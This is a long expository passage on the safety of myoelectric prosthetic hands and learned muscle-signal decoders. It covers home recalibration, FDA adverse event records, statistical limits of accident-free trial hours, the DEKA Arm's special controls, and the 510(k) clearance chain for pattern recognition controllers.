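When a prosthetic hand moves incorrectly at home, the wearer usually recalibrates it. Coapt's 2020 handbook for its Gen2 controller tells wearers whose prosthesis moves while they are relaxed to first check the app for electrodes that have lifted off the skin. If there are none, the decoder may be misclassifying rest as the unwanted movement. The wearer should then recalibrate that movement with slightly stronger contractions, and recalibrate "no motion" with the muscles properly relaxed. The *COAPT TASKA Guide*, for people who use the controller with the multi-grip TASKA hand, also suggests recalibrating if the hand changes grips at random.

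Letting wearers recalibrate the hand themselves is sensible, because they would soon stop wearing it if they needed an appointment every time sweat disrupted its control. But after recalibration, the decoder is no longer the one a clinician tested. In the United States, only a physician can order the controller, yet the wearer can change how it interprets muscle signals by pressing a button on the socket.

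The Gen2 system's Control Coach helps the wearer judge the result by rating each calibrated movement from one to five stars, and a white light comes on when a rating falls below a chosen level. It checks, among other things, whether the wearer contracted their muscles at the right times. By default, the controller merges new calibration data with the old, so one poor recording does not replace everything the decoder has learned. The wearer can undo the latest calibration or use the app to restore one they saved while control was good.

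A star rating describes only the calibration, however, and the cursor experiment showed that a decoder can fit its calibration recordings well without being better to use. The wearer has to use the hand to find out whether it now opens by mistake more often, and rare errors take a long time to appear.

Suppose the old calibration opened the hand by mistake once in 200 arm movements and the new one does so once in 50. The chance of seeing no error in the first 20 movements with the new calibration is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the wearer will probably think it is fine. The wearer would need to make about 150 movements to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Even then, an error is weak evidence that the new calibration is worse, because the old one would also produce at least one in 150 movements about half the time. A wearer can quickly recognise an unusable calibration, but can't quickly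 tell that errors have become four times as frequent.

A short routine after each recalibration would at least catch the worst cases. Before picking up anything hot, the wearer could grip something unbreakable and repeat a few of the arm movements from the pre-fitting test. The app could guide this routine and count any hand movement as an error, since the hand should stay closed throughout.

### Adverse event reports and recalls

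An error that injures someone may be reported to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's public *Total Product Life Cycle* database groups reports by type of device and lists 12 for powered hands from 2022 into 2026. The problems include fire, charging faults, a battery problem and excessive heating. Nine reports involved no symptoms in the patient, and the others involved a blister, pain and discomfort.

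None of the 12 reports has a code for unintended movement or failure to release, but some of the codes are too vague to rule out either problem. One report has the code "patient device interaction problem" and another has "insufficient information", and either code could describe a hand that closed on someone's finger.

Problems with learned controllers are harder to trace in FDA records. The FDA classes Coapt's controllers as skin electrodes, so its table for that category mixes reports about them with reports about unrelated electrodes. Common codes in the table include "low readings" and "unable to obtain readings", which fit a monitoring electrode better than a prosthetic hand that drops objects. The FDA lists no reports or recalls for DEKA-type arms, which have their own category.

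The recalls concern burns, fire and a power adapter rather than a decoder:

- The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Coapt Dome Electrodes* (2023) records a recall that Coapt began in October 2023. It covered 247 devices, and the reason was a risk of minor burns or blisters after more than 12 hours in sunlight or warmth, or if the battery was damaged (RegDataLab's *Z-0203-2024 Class II Ongoing*, 2023).
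- Coapt recalled 109 of its ControlSeal electrodes for the same reason, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0204-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2023).
- A 2024 recall in the powered hand category has nothing to do with prosthetic hands. It concerned a fire risk in Kinova's robotic arm, which is typically mounted on a wheelchair, as HealthExec reports in *FDA issues Class I update on robotic arms*.
- The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall AC wall adapter* (2005) records an older recall in the same category, of a wall adapter for battery-powered upper-limb prostheses.

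In May 2019, the health authority of the Balearic Islands passed on a warning from Spain's medicines agency about the Steeper Select, a conventional muscle-controlled hand. An electronic fault could lock the thumb and prevent the user from opening the hand (Direcció General de Planificació, Avaluació i Farmàcia, *Advertencia de seguridad*, 2019). The warning covered all models made or repaired since February 2013. Germany's regulator, BfArM, posted the manufacturer's notice the same week (*Urgent Field Safety Notice for Select Myoelectric Hand by Hugh Steeper Ltd*, 2019). The fault did not involve a learned decoder, but a wearer whose decoder keeps failing to recognize "open" has much the same difficulty releasing an object.

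Electronic faults are easier to report than decoding errors, because a technician can find them in the returned hand. If a decoding error makes the hand drop a glass, the wearer will more likely recalibrate the decoder and not report the error.

Adverse event reports cannot give an error rate. In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE)*, the FDA warns against using its reports to calculate rates or compare devices, and says that a report is not evidence that the device caused the event. The hours of use are also unknown. *Upper limb activity of twenty myoelectric prosthesis users* (2019) estimates that 800 to 1,000 people in the UK have a prescription for a muscle-controlled prosthesis, including some who never wear it. If 800 people wear one for 25 hours a week, they accumulate about 1 million hours a year. If 1,000 people wear one for 89 hours a week, the total is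 4.6 million. Both weekly figures fall within the range measured in the same study, so the hourly accident rate calculated from a given number of accidents could vary more than fourfold.

### What 3,000 hours without an accident can show

In a trial, the researchers know the hours of use and can ask about every accident. Suppose harmful events occur independently at an average rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in N hours is then

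P(no events) = e^(−rN)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which only 5% of such trials would have no events. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives rN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

upper limit on r ≈ 3/N per hour

In a trial, eleven people each wearing a hand for 46 hours a week would together reach 3,000 hours in about six weeks. If nobody had a harmful event, the true rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 hours. For someone who wears the hand eight hours a day, or 2,920 hours a year, that would mean about three harmful events a year. A single event during the trial would raise the upper limit to 4.7 per 3,000 hours, or about 4.6 events a year for the same wearer.

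Three errors a year would matter little if each one only dropped a fork, but they would be serious if each one caused a scald. To show with 95% confidence that scalds happen no more than once in ten years of use at eight hours a day, a trial would need about 88,000 hours without one. That would take 30 people wearing the hand eight hours a day for a year. No home trial described so far has recorded nearly that many hours.

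The formula also holds only if the researchers learn of every event. If participants report only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/N, so 3,000 hours provide no more assurance than 1,500 hours with complete reporting. For an error that the log cannot record, such as a false activation in the Chalmers study, more hours provide no more assurance.

An average can also hide one person's risk. If ten people each contribute 300 hours without an event, the upper limit for any one of them, judged on their own hours, is one event per 100 hours, or about 29 a year. This matters if people differ as much as they did in the arm-raising test, because good results with nine sockets are then weak evidence about the tenth. Recalibration also changes the decoder, so a wearer's hours do not all test the same one. The men in the above-elbow trial recalibrated every few hours of wear on average, so even a long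 accident-free record would include only a few hours with each man's final calibration.

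## The DEKA Arm and the US rules against unintended motion

Few manufacturers could run a trial long enough to rule out rare accidents, so a regulator usually has to judge a prosthesis on other evidence. In May 2014 the FDA authorised the DEKA Arm, a prosthesis with up to ten powered movements from the shoulder to the fingers. The FDA also wrote a rule for arms of this type, 21 CFR 890.3450.

The arm the FDA authorised had no learned decoder. Wearers controlled it with foot sensors, switches, muscle electrodes or a mixture of these. The rule does not mention learned classifiers, but the case is still relevant to them because the FDA lists unintended motion first among the risks, and because several of the arm's safeguards limit the harm from a wrong command whatever caused it.

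Innolitics' *DEKA ARM SYSTEM*, an online copy of the FDA's decision summary, explains that the wearer controls many movements with a few inputs by switching between modes. In hand mode the inputs move the hand and wrist, in arm mode they move the joints from the elbow up, and in standby nothing moves. A prosthetist decides which input drives which movement, and whether a muscle signal controls the movement proportionally or only turns it on and off.

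People who have lost the whole arm can steer the prosthetic hand through space with their feet. *Design Considerations in Upper Extremity Prostheses*, by Altobelli, Coulter and Perry, explains that the wearer indicates only a direction, such as up or forward, and the controller works out how each joint should move. A mistaken tilt of the foot can therefore move the whole arm.

### Why the arm got its own rule

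US law automatically places a new kind of medical device in class III, the strictest category, unless the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA found no equivalent for the DEKA Arm. In June 2012 the manufacturer, DEKA Integrated Solutions, asked for a lower class through the de novo process, which is for new devices of low to moderate risk. The law allows 120 days for this decision, but the FDA took nearly 23 months, according to the dates in its *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Upper Extremity Prosthesis* (2016). DARPA (2014), the US military research agency that funded the research programme behind the arm, says FDA approval was a goal from the start.

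The FDA put the DEKA Arm in class II, where a device must meet special controls, which are requirements written for its type. Any other company must meet the same requirements and submit its evidence to the FDA before selling such an arm. The rule was still in force in July 2026, when it appeared under *Physical Medicine Prosthetic Devices* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

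### Nine risks and the measures against them

The FDA listed nine risks and matched each with the measures that a manufacturer should take against it.

| Risk | Measures |
|---|---|
| Unintended motion | Tests of the electronic inputs, wireless links, electromagnetic interference, general performance, water and dust, durability and battery; software checks and hazard analysis; labelling |
| Adverse tissue reaction | Assessment of the materials that touch the skin |
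| Battery failure | Battery, water and dust tests; labelling |
| Electromagnetic incompatibility | Interference tests; labelling |
| Electric shock and similar hazards | Electrical safety tests; labelling |
| Gripping malfunction | Performance tests; software checks and hazard analysis; labelling |
| High-risk activities, such as driving | Labelling |
| Malfunction due to environmental conditions | Performance, battery, water and dust, wireless, interference and flammability tests; labelling |
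| Use error | Clinical studies; human factors studies; labelling |

The table lists more measures for unintended motion than for any other risk. Most are bench tests for physical causes, such as rain in a connector, a worn gear or a radio transmitter that disturbs the electronics. The table includes studies with people only for use error.

This division fits a learned decoder less well than an arm with fixed rules, where an unwanted movement usually comes from either a fault or a mistake by the wearer. When someone leans on a door and the decoder outputs "open", every component may be working as designed and the wearer has done nothing wrong. The error comes from the way this person's muscles, socket and posture interact with a decoder that learned from other examples, which a bench test without a wearer cannot reproduce.

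### What the special controls require

The text of the rule goes further than the table by requiring both bench and clinical tests to demonstrate "the accuracy of device features and safeguards", but it does not define accuracy or give a figure for it.

The manufacturer must also carry out a software hazard analysis, listing the ways the software could cause harm, judging how serious each harm would be, and showing what prevents or limits it. For a false "open", for example, the manufacturer would consider what the hand might be holding and whether anything stops the fingers once they start to move.

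The rules also require testers to check the arm's commands and safeguards in simulated use under worst-case conditions, and again after durability testing. The second check is useful because safeguards wear out too. A release button that works on a new arm may stick after two years of dust and spilled drinks.

In human factors testing, people carry out realistic tasks with the device to uncover mistakes that its design makes likely, such as forgetting which mode the arm is in. The manufacturer must also document clinical experience and any adverse events.

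Finally, the rule requires training, instructions and warnings, including a warning against activities such as driving. DEKA's label tells wearers not to drive with the arm, because a wrong movement could make them lose control of the vehicle. It also advises care with hot liquids, sharp or heavy objects and machinery. The warning is the only measure that the FDA's table lists for driving, so safety depends on whether the wearer follows it.

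### How the arm contains a wrong command

If the hand will not let go, the wearer can press a release button on it, and a second button is there in case the first fails. The button works even during a fault, when the controller ignores all other inputs. DEKA required the hand to release its grip in less than ten seconds, without a tool, while the arm has power. Even as an upper limit, ten seconds is a long time for someone whose fingers are caught. The requirement does not cover a dead battery, but an alarm warns the wearer about 15 minutes before the battery runs out, and the arm slows noticeably.

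Pressing either button for five seconds also releases the brakes in the elbow and shoulder, so the wearer can push the arm away. As a last resort, the wearer can take the arm off. This took an average of 14.4 seconds with the shoulder version and 17.6 seconds with the upper-arm version.

A wearer who has lost both arms may be unable to press the button. The studies included only one person with one amputation at the upper arm and the other at the shoulder blade. The FDA therefore concluded that DEKA had not shown the prosthesis to be safe for people who have lost both arms if either amputation is at the upper arm or higher.

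The DEKA Arm must slow to 130 millimetres per second or less when the hand is within 65 millimetres of the wearer's face. At that speed the hand takes half a second to cover that distance, which gives the wearer a chance to turn away. But the limit applies to the average speed over about one second. A hand that covered the 65 millimetres in a quarter of a second and then stopped would average only 65 millimetres per second, so it would meet the requirement as written.

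The controller calculates the hand's position from the angles of the joints. DEKA tested this with the arm approaching from the front, the side and above the head. This calculation does not account for anything the hand is holding, so a fork that sticks out 100 millimetres would reach the face before the slowdown had to begin. The below-elbow version has no powered elbow or shoulder, so the wearer's own arm brings the hand to the face.

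Someone who trips may tilt a foot sharply or tense every muscle, which could register as a command to the arm. When the foot sensors detect a fall, the controller ignores all inputs. A prosthetist can also set the arm up without foot sensors, according to the *LUKE Arm User Guide* (2016) from Mobius Bionics, which later sold the DEKA Arm as the LUKE Arm. An arm set up this way would presumably have no fall detection.

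The DEKA Arm starts in standby, a mode meant to prevent movement when the wearer is not using the arm. The wearer can return to standby by holding an input for one to three seconds. That is too slow to stop a movement already under way, so standby helps mainly when the wearer enters it in advance, for example before a walk.

The foot sensors also detect walking. A wearer quoted in the National Museum of Health and Medicine's *Advanced Bionic Prosthetic Arm Added to Medical Museum Collection* said, "Once I start moving my feet, the arm goes into Standby". The hand can keep its grip in standby, so the wearer does not drop what he is carrying. But according to the Mobius Bionics guide, walking blocks only the foot commands. Muscle signals can still move the arm unless the wearer selects standby, so this safeguard does little to protect someone who controls the hand with electrodes.

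If the signal from the foot sensors drops out, even for less than half a second, the arm stops. After two seconds it resets to standby. The arm also goes into a safe state if its control modules lose contact with one another, if it loses power, or if a sensor or motor gives a reading outside its normal range. In a fault the arm slows or stops and the hand stops where it is, so the hand doesn't drop a cup it is holding, but a trapped finger has to be freed with the release button.

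According to the decision summary on Innolitics, the arm can reach its safe state with a load of less than 3.9 kilograms. But the label gives a 20-pound (9-kilogram) bag of groceries as an example of what the arm can carry. A bag hanging from a straight arm strains the joints less than one held out in front, but the summary reports no fault test with the heavier load.

The hand can change grip only when it is within 10% of fully open. This keeps a mistaken grip change from disturbing a held object, as with the i-limb in the home trials.

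### What DEKA tested on the bench

DEKA put two arms through durability tests that simulated three years of use, with movements such as turning door knobs and lifting objects from tables to shelves. Depending on the test, the arm repeated a movement 4,000 or 28,000 times, which is about 4 or 26 times a day over three years. Some components could not last that long, so technicians serviced some of the arms after a simulated 18 months. The label now calls for a service at 18 months.

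The arm also withstood static discharges of up to 8,000 volts and interference from radio transmitters. To check the electrodes, DEKA had people use the shoulder version while they exercised and sweated, which it considered the worst case. These tests cover electrical noise and poor skin contact, but a learned decoder has other worst cases, such as an unfamiliar arm position or a socket that has shifted a centimetre since calibration.

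### What the studies with people showed

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tested two successive versions of the arm. The study reports 36 participants, 26 with the older version and ten with the newer. Five people tried both, so there were at most 31 individuals. Twenty-nine of the 36 completed all the objective tests. Four of the seven who stopped early did so because of scheduling or repair problems.

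The researchers compared the DEKA Arm with 26 participants' own prostheses. Participants were significantly slower with the DEKA Arm on two of eight performance measures, the Box and Block Test and a simulated feeding task, but rated it significantly better on two of four questionnaires. *Today's Medical Developments* reported that about 90% of participants could do something with the arm that they could not do with their own prosthesis, such as using a key or combing their hair.

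All ten users of the newer version had concerns about taking the arm home. Six worried about breakdowns and repairs, and four about unintended stoppages or safety. Safeguards may have contributed to the worry about stoppages, because an arm that stops whenever it detects a problem will sometimes stop when the wearer needs it. The concern about repairs was justified for at least one later user, a man whose arm needed six repairs during about six months of home use, including one for a broken position sensor in the thumb (*Use of the DEKA Arm for amputees with brachial plexus injury*).

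DEKA's own study followed ten people, three of whom had lost both arms. Each could use the arm at home for two weeks and was interviewed daily. They wore the older version for an average of seven hours a day and the newer one for six, and some used the arm for heavy work such as carrying hay bales and cleaning horse stalls. Participants rated the newer version's reliability as fair overall, though the last four rated it close to excellent.

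The company reported 3,000 hours of use in its studies, but most of these hours were probably not at home. If all six users of the older version and all nine users of the newer one had worn the arm at home for two weeks, at the average daily wear times, the total would be about 1,340 hours. It is also unclear whose hours the figure includes. In 2011 Altobelli and colleagues, of DEKA, attributed more than 3,000 hours to over 30 users of the older version, including people at the VA sites. They wrote that five participants had taken it home.

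The decision summary does not report how many adverse events occurred in either study. It lists abrasions, heat rash, bruising and blisters as probable risks, as with other arm prostheses, and injury to the wearer or a bystander as a possible result of a malfunction. Even if 1,340 hours passed without an accident, someone who wears the arm eight hours a day could still have six or seven accidents a year.

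The studies also did not report how often the arm moved when it should not have. The FDA's *Clinical Outcome Assessments in Composite Endpoint for Upper Extremity Prosthetics* presents the evaluation as a successful combination of five performance measures and six questionnaires, none of which is an error rate.

The FDA acknowledged the concerns about reliability but decided that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. The US Department of Defense was more cautious about who should use the arm. In its plan for supplying the arm to patients (DoD, 2017), it required each candidate to have a reliable companion who would attend the training and supervise use at home and elsewhere. It also excluded people taking medication that makes it risky to operate heavy equipment.

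### Containing errors without counting them

The FDA asked how the arm contains wrong commands but set no limit on how often they occur. There are good reasons for this. Offline accuracy is a poor guide to control in use, so an accuracy requirement of, say, 95% might have excluded a good controller and allowed a dangerous one. A release button works whether a flawed decoder, a loose wire or the wearer's mistake caused the hand to stick, and testers can check it in an afternoon.

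But safeguards contain only some errors, so the frequency of errors still matters:

uncontained errors per hour = wrong commands per hour × share that the safeguards do not contain

As a hypothetical example, suppose an arm's safeguards contain 95% of wrong commands. If the controller issues one wrong command every 100 hours, the wearer experiences an uncontained error every 2,000 hours, or about 1.5 a year at eight hours of use a day. If another controller on the same arm issues one every two hours, the wearer experiences 73 uncontained errors a year. Safeguards that are adequate for one controller may therefore be inadequate for another.

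The share of errors that are contained also depends on which errors the controller makes. The table shows how the DEKA Arm's safeguards would handle errors that a learned decoder could make.

| Decoder error | Safeguard on the DEKA Arm | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Misses "open" while the hand grips someone's fingers | Release buttons | The grip continues until the wearer presses a button |
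| Chooses another grip while the hand holds a jar | No grip change unless the hand is nearly open | Nothing, unless the decoder also outputs "open" |
| Bends the elbow towards the face | Slower movement near the face | A slower collision |
| Turns the wrist while the wearer is walking | Standby, if the wearer has selected it | The wrist turns if the wearer forgot |
| Opens the hand around a cup of hot coffee | A warning to take care with hot liquids | The cup falls |

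No mechanism on the arm prevents a false "open". The controller cannot distinguish it from an intended command to open the hand, and the signal that caused it may be well within the normal range and so not trigger the safe state. A user in the later trials of pattern recognition on this arm described this problem.

The human evidence for the authorisation also provides little information about muscle control of any kind. Everyone in DEKA's study used foot sensors or foot pads, and the military plan quotes a description of the arm as "operated predominantly by foot controls". Foot sensors avoid the socket shifts and arm-position effects that disturb muscle signals.

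A learned decoder would also make software testing harder. With fixed assignments, a tester can check that a signal above the threshold opens the hand and a signal below it does not. A learned decoder's boundaries change with every calibration, so the code could pass all its tests and still misclassify a particular person's muscle signals after recalibration. The rule requires instructions on programming the device, but has no specific requirement for software that changes after testing.

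A manufacturer could fill much of this gap within the existing rule. In simulated-use testing, it could include the disturbances from the pre-fitting test described earlier, use a freshly calibrated decoder for each participant, and count each kind of error separately. The rule's phrase about the accuracy of device features is broad enough to cover these counts but does not require them.

### Prostheses outside the rule

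The rule covers only arms with a powered elbow or shoulder that can move in more than two ways at once. It excludes arms with implanted controls and arms the wearer operates only with simple switches. The FDA's *Product Classification* describes these arms as turning multiple muscle signals into joint movements, which would include arms with a learned decoder. Coverage depends on how many joints can move together, regardless of how the controller works out the wearer's intention.

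A powered hand on its own therefore falls outside the rule. The eCFR's *External limb prosthetic component* puts powered hands, hooks, wrists, elbows and shoulders sold as components in class I, the lowest category, and manufacturers generally do not have to submit evidence to the FDA before selling them. The distinction makes some sense because a motorised shoulder can swing a hand into the wearer's face and a hand alone cannot, but it has little to do with decoding errors. A false "open" command can make the hand drop a cup whether or not there is a powered elbow above it.

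Even some powered arms with learned control would probably not qualify. The prosthesis in the above-elbow home trial moved only one joint at a time with pattern recognition, so it would not meet the condition of more than two simultaneous movements.

Innolitics' *Upper Extremity Prosthesis With Multiple Simultaneous Degrees Of Freedom* lists the DEKA Arm as the only device that the FDA has authorised under this rule. When a company sought clearance for a powered elbow, the Espire Elbow Pro, the FDA reviewed it under the regulation for skin electrodes instead (FDA, *K182757*, 2018). Learned controllers also reached the US market under the skin electrode regulation.

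## Learned controllers cleared in the United States as skin electrodes

In April 2017 the FDA cleared Coapt's Complete Control, a pattern recognition controller that a prosthetist builds into an existing powered prosthesis. Clearance lets a company sell a device because it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. To apply, the company submits a document called a 510(k).

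A substantially equivalent device has the same intended use as its predicate. If its technology differs, the company must also show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kind of safety question. Equivalence is relative to the predicate, so if nobody has published how often the predicate opens a hand by mistake, a buyer cannot use equivalence to estimate how often the new device will.

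The FDA classes Complete Control and its successors as cutaneous electrodes under 21 CFR 882.1320. The regulation, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 882.1320*, defines these as electrodes applied directly to the skin to record signals or to stimulate. This definition fits the metal contacts in a socket but not the computer that interprets their signals. Coapt notes that its second-generation controller sits inside the prosthesis and does not touch the wearer.

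### How a learned decoder entered the chain

The first device in the chain of predicates, Ottobock's MyoSystem with Customizing, had no decoder. The FDA cleared it in 2003. It let a prosthetist adjust a conventional prosthesis from a computer instead of taking it apart to change a coloured plug. According to Innolitics' *MYOSYSTEM WITH CUSTOMIZING (K032833)*, Ottobock compared it with its own earlier MyoSystem, which was exempt from FDA review.

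Ottobock then used the adjustable system as one of the predicates for the Axon-Bus, a hand and control system that the FDA cleared in June 2014. Ottobock's *510(k) Summary* (2014) describes direct control with one or two electrodes and several ways of switching between functions, including co-contraction. The company argued that the hand's higher speed posed no risk because it was faster than all the predicates. But speed also makes errors worse, because at the hand's top speed of 325 millimetres per second, a wrong command lasting 200 milliseconds could move the fingers up to 65 millimetres, more than half of the hand's full opening.

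Coapt chose the Axon-Bus as the predicate for Complete Control, which replaced the Axon-Bus's fixed rules with a learned decoder. Coapt's summary, available on Innolitics, describes the pattern recognition. Its table comparing the two devices lists their dimensions to a tenth of a millimetre but has no row for how each turns muscle signals into movements. In the row for "mechanism of action", Coapt wrote that a prosthetist assembles the components, and marked the row "Same".

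The next controller in the chain was Sense, from Infinite Biomedical Technologies in Baltimore, which the FDA cleared in October 2018 as equivalent to Complete Control. Sense lets the wearer recalibrate a single movement through an app. In the summary published by the FDA, the company states that its calibration method adds no risk to patient safety, but gives no test result to support this. The claim is not obvious, because with LDA, for example, recalibrating only "open" can also change which contractions close the hand.

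The FDA cleared Coapt's second generation, Gen2, in May 2019, 30 days after receiving the application. Gen2 used the same algorithm as the first generation, and a new phone app let wearers recalibrate it without a computer (Innolitics). In September 2019 the FDA cleared Ottobock's Myo Plus, which takes signals from up to eight electrodes. Wearers can recalibrate it themselves, as they can with Gen2. Ottobock compared Myo Plus with Sense (Innolitics).

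Infinite Biomedical's Glide, cleared in April 2024, uses vector summation rather than a learned controller. Each electrode is assigned a direction and given a strength that depends on its signal, and the sum of these vectors determines the movement. The prosthetist adjusts the settings, and the wearer does not have to calibrate it. Glide's predicate was the Axon-Bus (Innolitics).

Ottobock named Myo Plus and Glide, one from each branch, as predicates for its myosmart controller, which the FDA cleared on 22 April 2026. The published summary (FDA, 2026) lists "joint change detection" as an addition to the pattern recognition in Myo Plus. Ottobock considered that this addition gave prosthetists more options without raising new safety concerns.

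### What the companies tested

None of the public summaries gives an accuracy, a controller delay or an error rate.

| Device and clearance | Predicate | Tests closest to the wearer's control | Published result | Clinical data in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Control, April 2017 | Axon-Bus | "Calibration and Pattern Recognition Test" | Passed | None; Coapt states that none was required |
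| Sense, October 2018 | Complete Control | Simulated use with prosthetic components | Pass | None |
| Gen2, May 2019 | Complete Control | "Calibration and Pattern Recognition Test" | Pass | None; Coapt states that none was required |
| Myo Plus, September 2019 | Sense | Pattern recognition; adaptation to the user through calibration | Passed | None |
| Glide, April 2024 | Axon-Bus | Patient use of a prosthetic component | Pass | None |
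| myosmart, April 2026 | Myo Plus and Glide | Pattern recognition and machine-learning features, compared with the predicate | Within acceptable limits | None |

The companies also report electrical safety and electromagnetic interference tests, and they usually give the number of a technical standard, so an engineer can look up what the device had to withstand. They cite no standard for the pattern recognition tests. Depending on the company, "Pass" could mean that a seated tester produced each movement once or that the device went through 300 arm movements without a false activation.

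The companies probably have test results that they did not publish, and the FDA may have seen them. A pattern recognition test needs a pass criterion, and Ottobock's phrase "acceptable limits" implies that it set limits. In its 2022 application for a liner with built-in electrodes, Coapt asked to be told of any public request for the file so that it could remove confidential information (Innolitics), which means the file contains more than the public summary.

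Manufacturers also report different things about clinical studies. Ottobock states that it performed none for the Axon-Bus. Coapt states only that its controllers did not require human clinical testing, not whether anyone had tried them. People did use Coapt controllers in research, including the participants in the i-limb home trial. Infinite Biomedical reports that patients used the app for Sense, but not how many patients or any problems they had.

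Coapt argued that it did not need a clinical study because such devices had been on the market for years "with proven safety and efficacy". When its first generation was cleared in 2017, the predicate was a direct control system, so its record could provide little evidence about a learned decoder. Coapt used the same argument in 2019.

The registry entry *Regulatory Clearance of the Glide Control Strategy for Upper Limb Prostheses* describes a trial comparing Glide with direct control in daily life. The trial started in September 2024, five months after the FDA cleared Glide. Seven participants were to use both control methods over 24 weeks, in the clinic and unsupervised.

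The myosmart summary is the only one that mentions machine learning by name. Ottobock's statement that it tested these features against the predicate is more specific than a bare "Pass", but it doesn't describe the comparison. Ottobock could have had the same people use both controllers, or run both on recorded signals. If it compared offline accuracy, two controllers with equal scores could still perform very differently in use.

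Myosmart takes signals from two to four electrodes, and Myo Plus from three to eight. With four features per electrode, a decoder would receive 8 to 16 numbers per window with Myosmart and 12 to 32 with Myo Plus. Fewer electrodes may be enough for a few distinct movements, and fewer contacts can come loose, but similar movements may be harder to tell apart. In its table, Ottobock lists the difference but discusses only the electrodes' earlier clearances.

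The FDA took 205 days to clear myosmart, nearly seven times as long as it took to clear Gen2. The longer review is only weak evidence of closer scrutiny, because Gen2 was a smaller change to its maker's own device and the 205 days may include time that Ottobock spent answering questions. An outside reviewer assessed Glide, and the FDA reached its decision within 14 days (*K240884 Glide (91000-GL-X)*).

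Companies also have trouble comparing their products with a competitor's. Infinite Biomedical marked several of Complete Control's characteristics "unknown" and, when comparing test results, wrote that the predicate, like any device, would also have been tested. Ottobock listed Glide's use of pattern recognition as unknown, although Glide uses vector summation, according to its public summary. Publishing error rates would help later applicants as well as wearers.

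### Why the controller is in a higher class than the hand

A powered hand sold as a component is a class I device and generally doesn't need FDA clearance before sale (21 CFR 890.3420, eCFR). Its manufacturer is also exempt from most of the FDA's quality management rules, except those on records and complaint files. The maker of a learned controller must get clearance before selling it and follow the full quality rules, including those on design changes and corrective action.

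Under 21 CFR 890.9, a prosthetic hand loses its exemption if it works by a fundamentally different technology from others of its type, and a learned decoder might well count as such a technology. The companies do not explain in their summaries why they applied as electrode makers, but for each learned controller they could cite an earlier electrode clearance.

The rule written for the DEKA Arm covers complete arms, whereas Coapt, Infinite Biomedical and Ottobock sell these controllers without a hand, wrist or elbow. The separation is less clear in use, because Coapt's controller can drive an elbow. If a decoder moved a powered elbow, wrist and hand all at once, the complete prosthesis might meet the definition in the arm rule. (Coapt's 2017 comparison table gives the number of the arm rule, 890.3450, next to the name "cutaneous electrode". This looks like a slip, since the FDA's letter gives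 882.1320.)

The choice of rule affects what a company has to test. The arm rule requires simulated use under worst-case conditions and documented clinical experience. For ordinary skin electrodes, FDA's *Cutaneous Electrodes for Recording Purposes* (2020) offers optional criteria that a company can meet instead of comparing its product with a predicate. Average impedance, the resistance to alternating current, must not exceed 2,000 ohms. Noise and drift together must stay below about 150 microvolts, and the adhesive must hold when someone pours salt water over it. These tests are sensible for a disposable electrode, but the guidance excludes reusable and dry electrodes, so it would not suit most prosthetic sockets. It also has no criterion for what a computer does with the signal.

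### The case for treating the risk as low

The companies base their case on how little the controller changes. Infinite Biomedical writes that Sense does not replace or modify any function of the connected hand, wrist or elbow. The wearer can still use the hand's emergency release, if it has one, and can take the prosthesis off. A clinician must prescribe the controller. A prosthetist fits it and can refuse to send someone home with a decoder that does not work.

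Conventional hands also open by mistake, for example when a loose electrode makes the hand drop a cup, and the FDA lets companies sell them without any review. It would be odd to require a large trial only for learned controllers. A trial that could rule out rare scalds from dropped drinks would need tens of thousands of hours of wear, which a small company could hardly afford. The i-limb home trial has since given some support to the view that a large trial should not be required.

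These safeguards protect against some errors better than others. Taking off the prosthesis helps if the hand will not let go, but not if it has already dropped a cup. Each recalibration at home also weakens the prosthetist's supervision, and Coapt's 2019 app made home recalibration easier.

### What equivalence can carry forward

The counterargument is that the later clearances rely on a claim nobody has publicly tested. Coapt claimed that its controller raised no new safety issues compared with a direct control system. Infinite Biomedical then compared Sense with Coapt's controller, and Ottobock compared Myo Plus with Sense and later myosmart with Myo Plus. If the first comparison missed a difference in false activations, the later ones would not reveal it, because each used another learned controller as its main reference.

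Small losses could also add up. Suppose a company may call its controller equivalent if it causes up to 20% more false openings than the predicate. After three such steps, the rate could be

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73

times the original, an increase of 73%, although every step met the criterion. Nothing in the summaries suggests that this happened, and newer controllers may well be better. Without published rates, however, a prosthetist cannot tell.

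The FDA's decision not to require a long clinical trial is defensible for a hand that cannot reach the wearer's face on its own. But the claim that these controllers are as safe as their predicates needs more public evidence than a list of passed tests. A modest test could provide it by comparing how often the old and new controllers open the hand by mistake, an important error. Ten people could each make 300 arm movements with each controller while trying to keep the hand closed. At five seconds per movement, each person would spend 25 minutes on each controller. If the new controller doubled the rate of false openings from 2% to 4%, the total would rise from about 60 to about 120, a clear difference unless one or two people accounted for most of the false openings. The test would not rule out rare accidents.

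### Driving and other stated limits

Coapt's summaries state that wearers should not use the controller to operate motor vehicles or motor-driven equipment. They also exclude extreme sports, such as free climbing and paragliding, and activities that strain the wrist, such as push-ups and mountain biking. Coapt took these limits almost word for word from those for the Axon-Bus, a direct control system, and they include nothing specific to a learned decoder, such as a warning to test a new calibration before picking up a hot drink.

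The summaries for Sense, Myo Plus, Glide and myosmart do not mention driving. Manufacturers put detailed warnings in the instructions for use, so this omission does not mean that driving with these controllers is safe or permitted. A wearer should check the instructions for both the controller and the hand, since either may impose a limit.

### Whether FDA policy on AI reaches a retrained decoder

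In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them, and it can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on the whole life of such devices, recommending more detailed performance reporting and suggesting a "model card", a short public description of a model and its test results. Such guidance is not binding, and Ottobock's myosmart summary, dated 15 months after the draft, has no model card or performance figures.

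A company without an approved change plan must decide for itself whether each software change needs a new 510(k). A new 510(k) is required if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's 2026 letter to Ottobock refers the company to guidance on making this decision. FDA records show no approved change plan for Sense (FDA), and the letter and summary for myosmart do not mention one.

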